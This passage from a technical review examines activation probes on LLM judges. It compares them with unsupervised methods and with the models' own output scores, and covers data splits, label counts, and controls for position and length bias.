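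Maiya and colleagues' proposed explanation is that a supervised probe only needs the judgement to be present, while PCA needs it to be the largest source of variation. The worked example shows this. If an earlier layer represents the judgement at half the size, the first number of each centred difference is halved and the items become (1, 1), (0.5, −1), (−0.5, 1) and (−1, −1). The difference of means is (1.5, 0) and still separates the classes perfectly. But the first principal component becomes (0.45, 0.89), which groups item 1 with item 3 and item 2 with item 4, giving an accuracy of 50%. If we shrink the judgement gradually, PCA's accuracy stays at 100% until the judgement falls to 0.71 of its original size, then drops abruptly to 50%.

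An unsupervised probe that fails at some layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer lacks the information.

The best layer to probe varies between studies, but it is seldom near the start. Galatolo and Beloucif recommend layers from halfway to two thirds of the way through. Ying and colleagues settled on layer 33 of an 80-layer model. Sinha and colleagues fitted probes to three small models before and after six kinds of preference training, and found that the preference signal peaked in either the early-middle or the middle-late layers. Maiya and colleagues read the last layer, because performance stayed high through the final layers and common software makes the last one the easiest to extract. A researcher who can store activations from several layers should compare those layers.

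### Answer order and separate splits

Models often favour whichever answer comes first. If that preference is the same size for every item, it adds a constant to each raw difference, and centring removes it along with the word difference. But the preference may vary between items, and centring can't remove that variation.

Running each item in both orders can cancel the word difference and the position preference. With answer A first, the raw difference is V + P + J, where V is the word difference, P the preference for the first position on this item, and J the judgement in favour of A. With B first, the judgement changes sign and the other terms stay the same, giving V + P − J. Half the difference between the two is J. In the worked example, if item 1 gave (6, 4) in one order and (2, 2) in the other, the result would be (2, 1), the same as its centred difference. Running both orders doubles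 the number of prompts, and the cancellation is exact only if P is the same in both.

*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that linear probes on activations recorded before the verdict can predict whether a judge will change its choice when the answers swap places. This held for all four judges tested, and probes trained on one benchmark worked on another without changes. A judge's sensitivity to order is therefore partly predictable from a single run, which could help a researcher decide which items to run twice. The result doesn't show that P varies between items, since even a constant preference would change the verdict on close calls but not on clear ones.

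The researcher needs labelled data to choose settings such as the penalty, the token and the layer. The standard arrangement, which Gilg and colleagues followed, is to fit the probe on one set of items, compare settings on a second and run the final test on a third.

Using the test set to choose settings can inflate the result considerably. If 80 layers contained no information about the labels, a probe's accuracy at each layer on a 200-item test set would be 50%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If the layers' errors were independent, the best of the 80 would reach about 59% by luck. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but not zero.

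When labels are few, cross-validation uses them more efficiently. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher splits the data into five parts, fits the probe on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been the test set. Mukherjee and Sitaram do this, as do Ying and colleagues. The cross-validated score is still too high if the researcher also uses it to pick the best setting. To avoid this, the researcher can choose the setting by running a separate cross-validation inside each training portion.

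Both orders of a pair must stay on the same side of every split, as must comparisons that share an article. This matters even more for the signed copies in Sinha and colleagues' design, because a probe that has memorised a difference in the training data will automatically get its mirror image in the test data right.

Refitting the probe with shuffled labels is a check on these steps that takes little compute. Accuracy on held-out items should fall to about 50%, and anything clearly higher suggests a leak between the splits. The averages used for centring should come from the training items, so that the probe can score a single new item without a batch.

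### How many labels a probe needs

Researchers have trained useful probes on about a hundred to several thousand labels. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) used roughly 100 examples per class to detect persuasion in conversations. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained their probes on 256 human labels in one set of comparisons and 3,349 in another. Maiya and colleagues used 5,000 on the text-quality and common-sense tasks.

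Galatolo and Beloucif trained probes on between 10 and 1,000 labelled pairs. They used each probe to label a large collection of answers, trained a model on those labels, and had an LLM judge compare it with the same model before that training. Performance began to rise after 100 pairs. The trained model won or tied about 77% of the time with 250 pairs and 81% with 500, and improved only slowly after that. The probe's own accuracy may level off at a different point, because these results depend on the whole pipeline.

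Task difficulty matters more than these totals suggest. With 500 pairs and a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, the same method reached 75.3% accuracy on Nectar, a collection of chatbot answers ranked by GPT-4, but only 57.7% on HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences about assistant replies. Galatolo and Beloucif note that human raters agree with each other only about 63% of the time on HH-RLHF. They treat this as a ceiling that the probe approaches but, as on MT-Bench, a probe can score higher than the rate at which raters agree. If the raters judge independently, a probe that always chose the more popular answer would match a single rater on about 75% of these pairs, well above 57.7%.

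The variety of examples can matter as much as their number. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) had language models write 10 to 590 labelled conversations per probe, for detecting high-stakes situations, harmful replies and failures to follow instructions. The training data for instruction-following had to include many kinds of example, because no kind could substitute for another. For high-stakes situations, one kind was enough, and adding others helped almost nothing. A researcher labelling answers about cooking, law and code should probably start with some of each, then check whether a probe trained on one topic works on the others.

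Testing a probe also requires labelled items. If the probe's accuracy is about 80%, a test set of 100 items gives a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, and reducing the margin to 4 points takes about 385 items. A simple probe can require fewer items than that for training.

Even an unsupervised probe needs a few labels to establish which end of its direction corresponds to which class. If the probe separates the classes with 80% accuracy, choosing the orientation that matches the majority of nine random labelled items gives the right answer 98% of the time. At 60% accuracy, the same check is right only 73% of the time. Choosing the orientation that scores better on the test set, as Burns and colleagues did, guarantees an accuracy of at least 50%, so a score of 52% is weak evidence that the probe separates the classes.

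### The objection to unsupervised probes

An unsupervised probe finds a prominent feature of the activations, but that feature may not be the judgement. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argue this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, using two theorems and a series of experiments.

The theorems concern contrast-consistent search (CCS), Burns and colleagues' method of looking for two probabilities that add up to one, with the smaller close to zero. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's probabilities that the two completed prompts are true, CCS minimises

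[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

Any yes-or-no property of a question can bring both terms to zero, although the idea was that few features other than truth would bring them close to it. For example, a probe that outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and the reverse for the others, has a loss of exactly zero. The other theorem, which uses a slightly corrected loss, shows that for any CCS probe and any pattern of answers, some probe gives those answers with the same loss.

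These results show that the loss can't identify truth by itself, but as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show that training will find a bad probe or that a linear probe could even express one. To address this, the researchers asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive, and added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The unsupervised methods' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. PCA and many of the CCS probes had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed".

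In a more realistic version, each prompt included a character called Alice's opinion of the review, randomly chosen to be positive or negative. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, which was the intended target. They may not have found a representation of what Alice thinks, because, as the researchers point out, the direction could simply track whether the word given as Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt.

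*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, by Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), suggests why "Banana" causes trouble even though it appears in both prompts of a pair and should cancel. A model may represent combinations of features, such as "positive together with banana", as separate directions. These combinations differ between the two prompts, so they remain after subtraction. They also differ between the banana items and the shed items, so subtracting one overall average doesn't remove them.

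The worked example can show both the problem and the remedy that Laurito and colleagues propose. Suppose items 1 and 3 contain "Banana", which adds (0, 3) to their raw differences, and items 2 and 4 contain "Shed", which adds (0, −3). The overall average is still (4, 3), and the centred differences become (2, 4), (1, −4), (−1, 4) and (−2, −4). The first principal component now lies almost entirely along the second number, so it separates "Banana" from "Shed". If we instead centre each group separately, by subtracting (0.5, 4) from the banana items and (−0.5, −4) from the shed items, we get (1.5, 0), (1.5, 0), (−1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and PCA recovers the judgement for all four items.

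In practice, the researcher doesn't know the groups in advance. Cluster normalisation finds them by averaging the two activations in each contrast pair and clustering the averages. The verdict word and the judgement should largely cancel in these averages, so the clusters should reflect other features, such as the added word. The method centres and rescales each cluster separately before fitting the probe. Laurito and colleagues tested it on Mistral-7B, with logistic regression as a supervised comparison. The last two rows of the table use true and false claims, with and without an introduction about a careful Professor Smith.

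| Accuracy | PCA | PCA, clustered | CCS | CCS, clustered | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Claims, plain prompt | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Claims, Professor Smith | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The method largely fixes the random-words problem. For Alice's opinion, it helps CCS a lot and PCA hardly at all. It doesn't make the probes less sensitive to the prompt, a problem Farquhar and colleagues also found with Chinchilla. Logistic regression scored 0.81 with both prompts (last column), so the information was equally easy to read with labels. The introduction seems only to have made it more prominent, which may explain the sensitivity.

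Clustering could also make the probe worse. If nearly all the claims in one cluster are true, centring that cluster removes most of the difference between true and false claims, as centring does in any unbalanced dataset.

The objection may also be somewhat weaker than the original experiments suggest. Laurito and colleagues found that only a few CCS probes on Mistral-7B followed Alice's opinion, and that the effect on other models was smaller than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. On preference data from MT-Bench, Maiya and colleagues' PCA probes agreed with the human majority about as well as their supervised probes did. The judgement was apparently the most prominent feature in that data, perhaps because the prompt asked for that comparison. But Maiya and colleagues could only know this because they had human labels to check against.

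Burns has suggested that even if several features in a model behave like truth, there may be few enough to list and examine one by one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because predicting internet text requires a model to keep track of what many people and groups believe, and each of those sets of beliefs could be as consistent as the model's own. They expect future methods with stricter consistency requirements to have the same problem. Nobody has counted these features, so the disagreement is unresolved.

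For a researcher who wants to match human preferences, labels largely avoid the problem because they specify which feature to look for. Logistic regression on labelled data worked well throughout Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. Labels help less when the researcher wants to know what a model believes about questions that people can't answer, which was the original reason for avoiding them. The researcher can at least take questions with known answers, add a distracting word or opinion to the prompts, and check whether the probe's output follows the added text.

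## Comparing the probe with the model's own answer

A probe that agrees with people 80% of the time may still be pointless, because asking the model directly might work as well. This is hard to test because the same model can give its answer in several ways, and some make it look much worse than others. Maiya and colleagues found that probes did better than prompting in almost every case, while a later study of multiple-choice questions found nearly the opposite.

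### One judge, several verdicts

Suppose we ask a model to judge whether an answer is correct and reply YES or NO. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and software then picks one. A "YES" looks the same whether its probability was 51% or 99%, and the reply can change between runs if the software picks at random.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) therefore compares its method with the probabilities instead of the word. It adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that count as YES, does the same for NO, and computes

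p(YES) = P_yes / (P_yes + P_no).

Anyone can calculate this without seeing the activations if the model's interface returns token probabilities. The logarithm of P_yes/P_no, often called the margin, contains the same information on a scale centred on zero. A positive margin means YES is more likely than NO.

A judge's margins can rank answers well even when its verdicts are poor. Suppose two correct answers have margins of 5 and 4, and two wrong ones have margins of 3 and 1. With a threshold of 0, the judge says YES to all four, so its accuracy is 50%. But every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1, and raising the threshold to 3.5 would make all four verdicts correct. A supervised probe learns its threshold from labels, so it would beat the judge's stated verdicts here even if it contained no information beyond the margin.

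According to *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in these output scores. On a task with exact labels, the YES–NO margin scored between 0.887 and 0.980 at ranking valid items above invalid ones, where 1 is perfect. A probe raised that score by 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but by only 0.008 for one with 8 billion. Across 90 combinations of prompt and model, the stated answers depended mostly on how far the threshold was off, while the ranking barely changed, and correcting the threshold closed the gap.

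This is a strong argument against comparing a probe only with the model's stated verdicts. It is weaker for qualities such as coherence, because human raters may apply a different standard from the model's, and changing the threshold cannot fix that difference.

### Choosing the better of two texts

Maiya and colleagues tested models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families, with 0.5 billion to 123 billion parameters. On MT-Bench, their probes had an F1 of roughly 0.8, which was higher than prompting the same models achieved. They then used six more datasets, three with ratings of summaries or stories (NEWSROOM, SummEval and HANNA) and three that test common sense, for example by asking which ending fits a story.

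Their main baseline compares the model's probabilities for "1" and "2", runs each pair in both orders and averages the results. This handles position bias well. Let b be the judge's preference for whichever answer comes first and j its preference for answer A, both measured in log-odds. The averaged probability for A is

[σ(b + j) + 1 − σ(b − j)] / 2,

which is above one half exactly when j is positive. With b = 3 and j = 0.5, the judge picks the first answer in both orders, with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.92. The average for A is still 0.52, so the corrected verdict is A. A misplaced threshold therefore can't explain a probe's advantage over this baseline, unless the position bias itself changes when the answers swap places.

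The unsupervised probes beat order-corrected prompting for every model except the smallest, Qwen 2.5 0.5B. They also beat asking for a rating from 1 to 5, with or without weighting the possible ratings by their probabilities. This comparison is more informative than the one with supervised probes, because neither the unsupervised probes nor the prompted models used human labels, apart from the few needed to fix a probe's sign. The supervised probes did better still, but they were trained on 5,000 labelled examples, while the prompted models were given none. Some of their lead may come from information about the raters in those labels.

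Within a model family, a small model with an unsupervised probe almost always beat much larger models that were only prompted. Maiya and colleagues conclude that using large models as judges may waste computation on such tasks. They tested models from 2024 and expect the gap to narrow as models get better at following instructions.

For the contrast pairs, Maiya and colleagues wrote the start of the model's reply so that the next token had to be a choice, but they don't mention doing this for the prompted judge. If they didn't, the judge's most likely first token might be a word such as "Summary", and its probabilities for "1" and "2" would be less meaningful.

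### Lettered and cloze scoring

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) report the opposite result in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, concluding that hidden states mostly do not. They tested 12 models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They used 50 labelled questions to estimate a difference-of-means direction for correct answers, and compared it with two ways of reading the model's output.

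A multiple-choice question might ask which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis, with the options oxygen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen and helium. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists the options as A to D, and the model's answer is the most probable letter. In cloze scoring, the prompt contains only the question, and the model's answer is the option whose text is the most probable continuation.

Cloze scoring can pick the wrong answer even when the model gives the right one a higher total probability. Suppose the model gives "oxygen" a probability of 0.35, "CO2" 0.25 and "carbon" 0.30, with "dioxide" following "carbon" 95% of the time. Then "carbon dioxide" scores 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285, which is lower than the score for "oxygen". The two names for the right gas have a combined probability of 0.535, but cloze scoring counts only the wording used in the answer options. Lettered scoring avoids this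 because the model only has to choose the letter of the right option.

A common correction is to score each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long answers aren't penalised for their length. Here carbon dioxide scores √0.285 = 0.53, which gives the right result. But the correction also favours any answer whose later words are easy to guess from its first.

Whether the direction beat the model's own answer depended on how that answer was scored. On the three knowledge benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and MMLU), the direction scored below the best lettered baseline in all 36 combinations of model and benchmark, by 3.4 to 26.0 points. It beat cloze scoring in 34 of the 36, so a researcher who had tried only cloze scoring would have reported hidden knowledge in nearly every case.

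A better probe would probably not have changed this. The simple direction did as well as logistic regression, and with 200 labelled questions instead of 50 it was still 8.2 to 12.8 points behind the model's own answer. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that on these benchmarks the direction reads out the model's decision about the answer. An imperfect reading of that decision will usually be less accurate than the decision itself.

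The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The direction was more accurate than the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points, but had no advantage for Qwen2.5-14B. A direction that used the text of the answers without the questions kept 96% of the accuracy and also worked on separate true and false statements. The direction therefore seems to detect whether an answer is true as a statement on its own, which smaller models' outputs often fail to reflect when the options include a popular falsehood.

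The scoring format can't fully explain the disagreement with Maiya and colleagues, because choosing between "1" and "2" is itself a form of lettered scoring. The kind of judgement is a more likely reason. Exam questions have one right answer, and models have seen many of them in this format, but neither is true of questions about which of two stories is more surprising. This is a guess, and testing it would require running both kinds of task with the same models and fitting method.

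### Hidden factual knowledge

A claim of hidden knowledge should hold against every reasonable way of scoring a model's output, since the scoring method can make the output look better or worse. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) build this requirement into their definition in *Inside-Out*. For each question, they collect correct and incorrect answers and measure knowledge as the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. They define a model as having hidden knowledge if a score computed from its internals ranks more pairs correctly than any score computed from its output probabilities.

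*Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs* used about 1,700 questions from an existing dataset, EntityQuestions. They covered four kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book or which company makes a product. The study sampled 1,000 answers to each question from the model being tested, to get plausible wrong answers, and added the correct answer if it was missing. It compared a linear probe with three output scores: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability corrected for length, and P(True), the probability of "True" when the prompt asks whether a given answer is correct.

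One of their examples asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a Volvo bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B, without the length-corrected one:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
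| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks every pair correctly but gives every answer a probability below 0.5. As a yes-or-no classifier with the usual threshold, it would reject both correct answers, so a probe can have a misplaced threshold too.

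The probe ranked more pairs correctly than any output score for all three main models and all four kinds of fact. The average gap was 40%, so if the best output score ranked half the pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. The gap was 14% for Llama-3-8B, 48% for Mistral-7B and 57% for Gemma-2-9B. In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, a larger model, it was still 12.5%. P(True) was the best output score in every case. Llama's gap would have looked much larger if Gekhman and colleagues had measured only the probability of generating each answer.

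On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer (for example, "Volvo Buses") above every wrong one, even though the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts. Recognising an answer can therefore differ greatly from producing it, so the probability of generating an answer is a poor measure of what a judge can tell about it.

The study avoids the threshold problem because only the order of the scores matters. It also kept the people, companies and works in the test questions out of the training set, so the probe couldn't memorise facts about them. But only the probe was trained on labelled answers. Fitting a combination of the three output scores on the same labels would have made the comparison fairer.

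### Removing output confidence from a probe's score

Even if a probe does worse than the output, it may contain something the output lacks. To find out, a researcher can measure how well the probe predicts the label after removing what the output already predicts. For a probe score s, a human rating h and an output score m, the partial correlation is

(r_sh − r_sm r_mh) / √((1 − r_sm²)(1 − r_mh²)),

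where r_sh is the correlation between s and h, and so on. Suppose the probe correlates with the ratings at 0.6, the output correlates with them at 0.7, and the probe and output correlate with each other at 0.8. The partial correlation is (0.6 − 0.56) / √(0.36 × 0.51) = 0.09. The probe's respectable 0.6 comes almost entirely from information that the output also contains.

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) applied a rank-based version of this to 14 models. Its probes predicted how badly each model had guessed the next token in ordinary text. The paper controlled for the model's confidence, measured as the probability of its most likely token, and for the overall size of the activation. In GPT-2, these controls reduced the correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's errors from 0.514 to 0.289. Across the 14 models, they removed 60.3%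 of the correlation on average, ranging from 43.8% to 75.8%.

That figure could be larger or smaller for a probe trained on human preferences. The error on a token is by definition a function of the output probabilities, so confidence was bound to explain much of it. In some models, the signal left after accounting for confidence was useful. When Carmichael let a probe flag 20% of answers, it caught about one in eight of the confident errors that monitoring confidence had missed. In other models, including Llama 3B and 8B, almost no signal was left.

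### Scoring one text at a time

Developers often need to score a single text without another text to compare it to. Several groups, including Lai and colleagues in work that Mukherjee and Sitaram cite, have tried to get better scores from the judge model's internals. The usual method, asking the judge for a number, is a weak baseline because its ratings are inconsistent. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) sampled ten ratings of each answer from each of 12 judges. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time.

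The judges also produced many ties. Llama 3 70B, scoring answers from 1 to 5, gave the answer GPT-4 preferred a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and the same score in 42.5%. Breaking the ties at random would give an accuracy of about 71%, but nearly a third of the correct choices would come from those random guesses.

Token probabilities can break ties without guessing. If a judge gives one text a 70% chance of an 8 and a 30% chance of a 7, and another a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, its most likely rating is 8 for both. The probability-weighted ratings are 7.7 and 8.4. Girrbach and colleagues compared this method with plain ratings, the probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is good, and a linear probe. These are the average accuracies over ten sets of paired answers, with each answer scored separately:

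| Judge | Rating from 1 to 10 | Weighted rating | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Prometheus 7B | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.73 |

The weighted rating matched the probe for Phi-4 without any training, but it did badly for Qwen3 14B, where the probability of "yes" matched the probe instead. So no single output score is enough to represent what a model can express. Prometheus, a model trained specifically as a judge, scored zero, far below guessing, because it didn't reply in the requested format. Its score therefore doesn't measure its ability to judge.

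The order of the methods changed when the task was to match ratings instead of choosing between answers. Phi-4's plain and weighted ratings both had an average correlation of 0.59 with the reference ratings, compared with 0.46 for its probe. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that training the probe on yes-or-no labels pushed its scores towards the extremes. That would lower the Pearson correlation, which they used, without necessarily making the ranking worse.

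In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to expert ratings of SummEval's summaries. The judges' reported scores were probability-weighted ratings, rounded to whole numbers. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between each method and the experts on 320 test summaries.

| Quality | Gemma 3 27B, reported | Gemma 3 27B, probe | Qwen 3.5 27B, reported | Qwen 3.5 27B, probe |
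|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.679 | 0.590 | 0.679 |
| Consistency | 0.639 | 0.555 | 0.532 | 0.615 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.581 | −0.106 | 0.587 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.517 | 0.521 | 0.578 |

The probes win in seven of the eight comparisons. The judges' agreement with the experts on fluency is very low, but alpha can be negative even when a judge ranks summaries in the same order as the experts. If experts rate four summaries 5, 5, 5 and 4 and a judge rates them 3, 3, 3 and 2, alpha with squared differences is −0.47, because the judge always rates two points lower and each set of ratings varies little. Something similar probably happened here. The experts gave about 90% of the summaries a 4 or 5 for fluency, while the judges were instructed to penalise formatting problems, and every summary in SummEval is in lower case.

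Haldar and colleagues checked how much of the gap came from the scale. They fitted a model to the judge's five rating probabilities, using the same 1,280 labelled summaries the probes were trained on. Alpha for fluency rose to 0.380 for Gemma and 0.392 for Qwen, which closed 80% and 72% of the gaps in the table. The probes' alphas were still about 0.2 higher.

The remaining gap of 0.2 is better evidence for probes than the original gap, but it has two possible explanations. The judge may have computed a more accurate assessment than its score reflects, or the probe may have learned more than the output model about what these experts reward, because it has more than 5,000 inputs and the output model has five.

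The largest gains over prompting come from small judges. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the activations of models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to score solutions to maths and science problems. The classifiers beat prompting the same models by more than 20 points of F1 on most tasks, and reached 80% to 90% when they only had to separate good solutions from bad. The labels came from another language model, DeepSeek-V3, so the results measure agreement with that model. The prompted baseline was also very weak. On one benchmark, Qwen3-0.6B had an F1 of 18% for judging logic, while guessing would give about 20% with what were presumably five possible scores. Li and colleagues didn't fit the small models' output probabilities to the same labels, so it is unclear how much of the gain required activations.

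### Baselines for a fair comparison

The most useful baseline is the model's output probabilities, fitted on the same labelled items as the probe. For a choice between two answers, this can be a logistic regression with only two parameters, applied to the margin between the answers averaged over both presentation orders. The researcher should also report the unfitted output, because fitting can reduce agreement with human labels. When Haldar and colleagues fitted a rising curve from the judge's weighted rating to the experts' scale, agreement fell in five of the six comparisons that did not involve fluency.

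Researchers should put as much effort into the prompt as into the probe. If they use validation data to compare 40 layers and several regularization penalties, they should also use it to compare a few prompt wordings and answer formats, including one with lettered options. Otherwise, they may be comparing the best of a hundred probes with a single untested prompt.

To find out whether the probe adds anything, the researcher can fit

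log-odds of the label = a·m + c·s + d,

where m is the output margin and s is the probe's score, and compare its held-out accuracy with that of a fit on m alone. The scores used in this fit must come from items the probe wasn't trained on, or the fit will give the probe far too much weight.

The probe and the model's output are tested on the same items, so telling whether a gap in accuracy could be due to chance requires knowing how often they disagree, as well as their accuracies. For example, the probe might get 160 of 200 items right and the output 150. If they disagree on 30 items and the probe is right on 20 of them, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 10% of the time. If they disagree on only 12 and the probe is right on 11, it would occur by chance 0.6% of the time.

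A judge that reasons before answering is a stronger baseline than any of these. Maiya et al. and Haldar et al. both read the verdict immediately after the prompt, whereas many current models write out long reasoning first. Reasoning could let the model use information that goes unused in an immediate verdict, which would shrink the probe's lead. But reasoning also takes far more computation, so a probe that only matched a reasoning judge would still be useful.

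The last baseline uses no language model. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a probe to choose among four sampled answers to each question. On the 39 questions with both right and wrong answers, the probe picked a right one 34 times, against 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only the answers' length and format picked a right one 35 times.

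## Checking for length, position and other surface cues

If the better answer comes first in 70% of the training pairs, a probe can score 70% on them by always choosing the first answer, without using any information about quality. Randomising the order, or running each pair in both orders, solves that problem. Length is harder to control because it is a property of the answer itself.

People's ratings tend to go up with length, but the direction depends on the task. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), an increase in length of one standard deviation went with 5.56 more rating points, compared with 1.93 for a similar increase in lists and headings. *Foundational Autoraters* (2024) found that in RewardBench, a collection of paired answers, the preferred answer was the longer one in 79.1% of the chat pairs but only 6.5% of the maths pairs. A probe that always chose the shorter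 answer would therefore score about 93% on maths.

Mukherjee and Sitaram offer the most thorough test of whether probes on LLM judges detect more than surface cues such as length. On their main benchmark, choosing the shorter answer works very well.

### A benchmark on which the shorter answer usually wins

The benchmark, LLMBar, comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023). Each item is an instruction with two answers, only one of which follows it. For the largest group of adversarial pairs, the researchers had a weak model, LLaMA-7B, answer the instruction, then paired its answer with one that a stronger model or a person had written for a similar but different instruction. For example, if the instruction is to suggest names for a bakery, the right answer might be LLaMA-7B's bare list of names and the wrong one a polished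 paragraph describing a bakery.

Zeng and colleagues then ran four ChatGPT-based judges on each candidate pair in both orders, and dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They checked the rest by hand, which left 319 adversarial pairs. Two experts agreed on 57 of a sample of 60, so the labels are fairly clean. But the filter makes a score below 50% less surprising, because it kept pairs that ChatGPT mostly got wrong, and judges with similar biases will get many of them wrong too.

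Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 judges from 21 model families on these pairs. The table gives average agreement with the human labels.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Stated verdict | 0.483 |
| Verdict averaged over both orders | 0.456 |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 0.799 |
| Probe on the logit lens | 0.758 |
| Probe on the residual stream | 0.846 |
| Residual-stream probe, surface features removed | 0.686 |
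| The same, with shuffled labels | 0.507 |

Averaging over both orders makes the verdicts less accurate here, because the judges' other errors put them below chance. A judge that chose by position alone would score 50%, so position bias raises a below-chance score towards 50%, and averaging removes that effect. The same judges had a median accuracy of 0.89 on an easier set of pairs.

The residual-stream probe's 0.846 is far above 0.456, but less than five points above the 0.799 from the shorter-answer rule. The logit-lens probe scores below that rule. Mukherjee and Sitaram also found a direction for length in their judges' residual streams, so a linear probe could easily have learned to read it.

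### Regressing out the surface features

Their main control removes the surface features from the activations before fitting the probe. Let z be a list of surface features for a pair, such as the difference in length. For each number xⱼ in the probe's input, the researcher fits

xⱼ = aⱼ + cⱼ·z + rⱼ

by least squares and keeps only the leftover part, rⱼ. Across the items used for the fit, the leftovers have no linear relation to any feature in z. Mukherjee and Sitaram used nine features, covering length, position, formatting and wording. The residual-stream probe still reached 0.686 afterwards, and the logit-lens probe 0.610. In other words, the residual-stream probe kept a little over half of its margin above chance. For all 50 judges, the corrected probe beat the same probe with shuffled labels.

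On the four benchmarks where the two were compared, removing length alone had almost the same effect as removing all nine features, so length was evidently the most important of the cues measured.

This kind of regression can leave some information about length in the activations. Suppose we have eight pairs in which the longer answer always wins. In four of them the first answer is longer, by 100, 100, 100 and 300 tokens, and in the other four it is shorter by the same amounts. Suppose one number in the activation is 1 when the first answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter. Regressing this number on the length gap, in hundreds of tokens, gives a slope of 0.5. For the pairs in which the first answer is longer, the leftover is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 when the gap is 100 tokens and 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 when it is 300. The signs reverse for the other four pairs. The leftovers depend only on length and have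 zero correlation with the length gap, yet their sign correctly predicts the winner in six of the eight pairs.

With a more flexible probe, the regression can make the problem worse. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) used a small decision tree to predict which bank customers would subscribe to a deposit. As an extreme test, they regressed the answer itself out of the inputs. The AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.98, when it should have fallen. It still reached 0.99 when they first shuffled the inputs, which removed any real information about the answer. The regression had shifted the values for the two classes by tiny, different amounts, and the tree could split on those differences. Logistic regression did get worse, as it should. This is another reason to prefer a linear probe, and to be careful when combining this control with a neural network.

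The correction can also remove information about quality. If an instruction asks for one sentence and the wrong answer is three paragraphs, the answer's length is part of why it is wrong. So 0.686 could be too high because some length information remains, or too low because the correction removed some information about quality.

### Balancing and matching

A second check, which doesn't need the regression, is to test the probe on a length-balanced set, where the shorter answer wins about as often as the longer one. A probe that had learned only length would score about 0.5 on such a set. On a length-balanced subset of LLMBar, Mukherjee and Sitaram's probe scored 0.684, against 0.482 for the order-averaged verdict. This check deals with the eight-pair example above, because knowing which answer is longer doesn't help on a balanced set. The close match with 0.686 is also reassuring, since the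 two controls fail in different ways.

The verdicts scored 0.482 when length no longer favored the wrong answer. If a preference for long answers were the judges' only problem, their verdicts should have been clearly better than chance here. Something else in the pairs must also have misled them, perhaps the polished style.

Balancing discards a lot of data. The shorter answer wins in about 80% of the 319 pairs, so a subset with equal numbers of pairs won by the shorter and the longer answer can contain at most about 128 pairs. Balancing can also change what the test measures. *Confounds in neuroimaging* gives the example of matching men and women on strength, which discards most of the strongest and weakest people. Matching answers on length would discard pairs with very large differences in length. Hamdan and colleagues warn that dropping items this way can inflate test scores if the dropped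 items were harder to classify.

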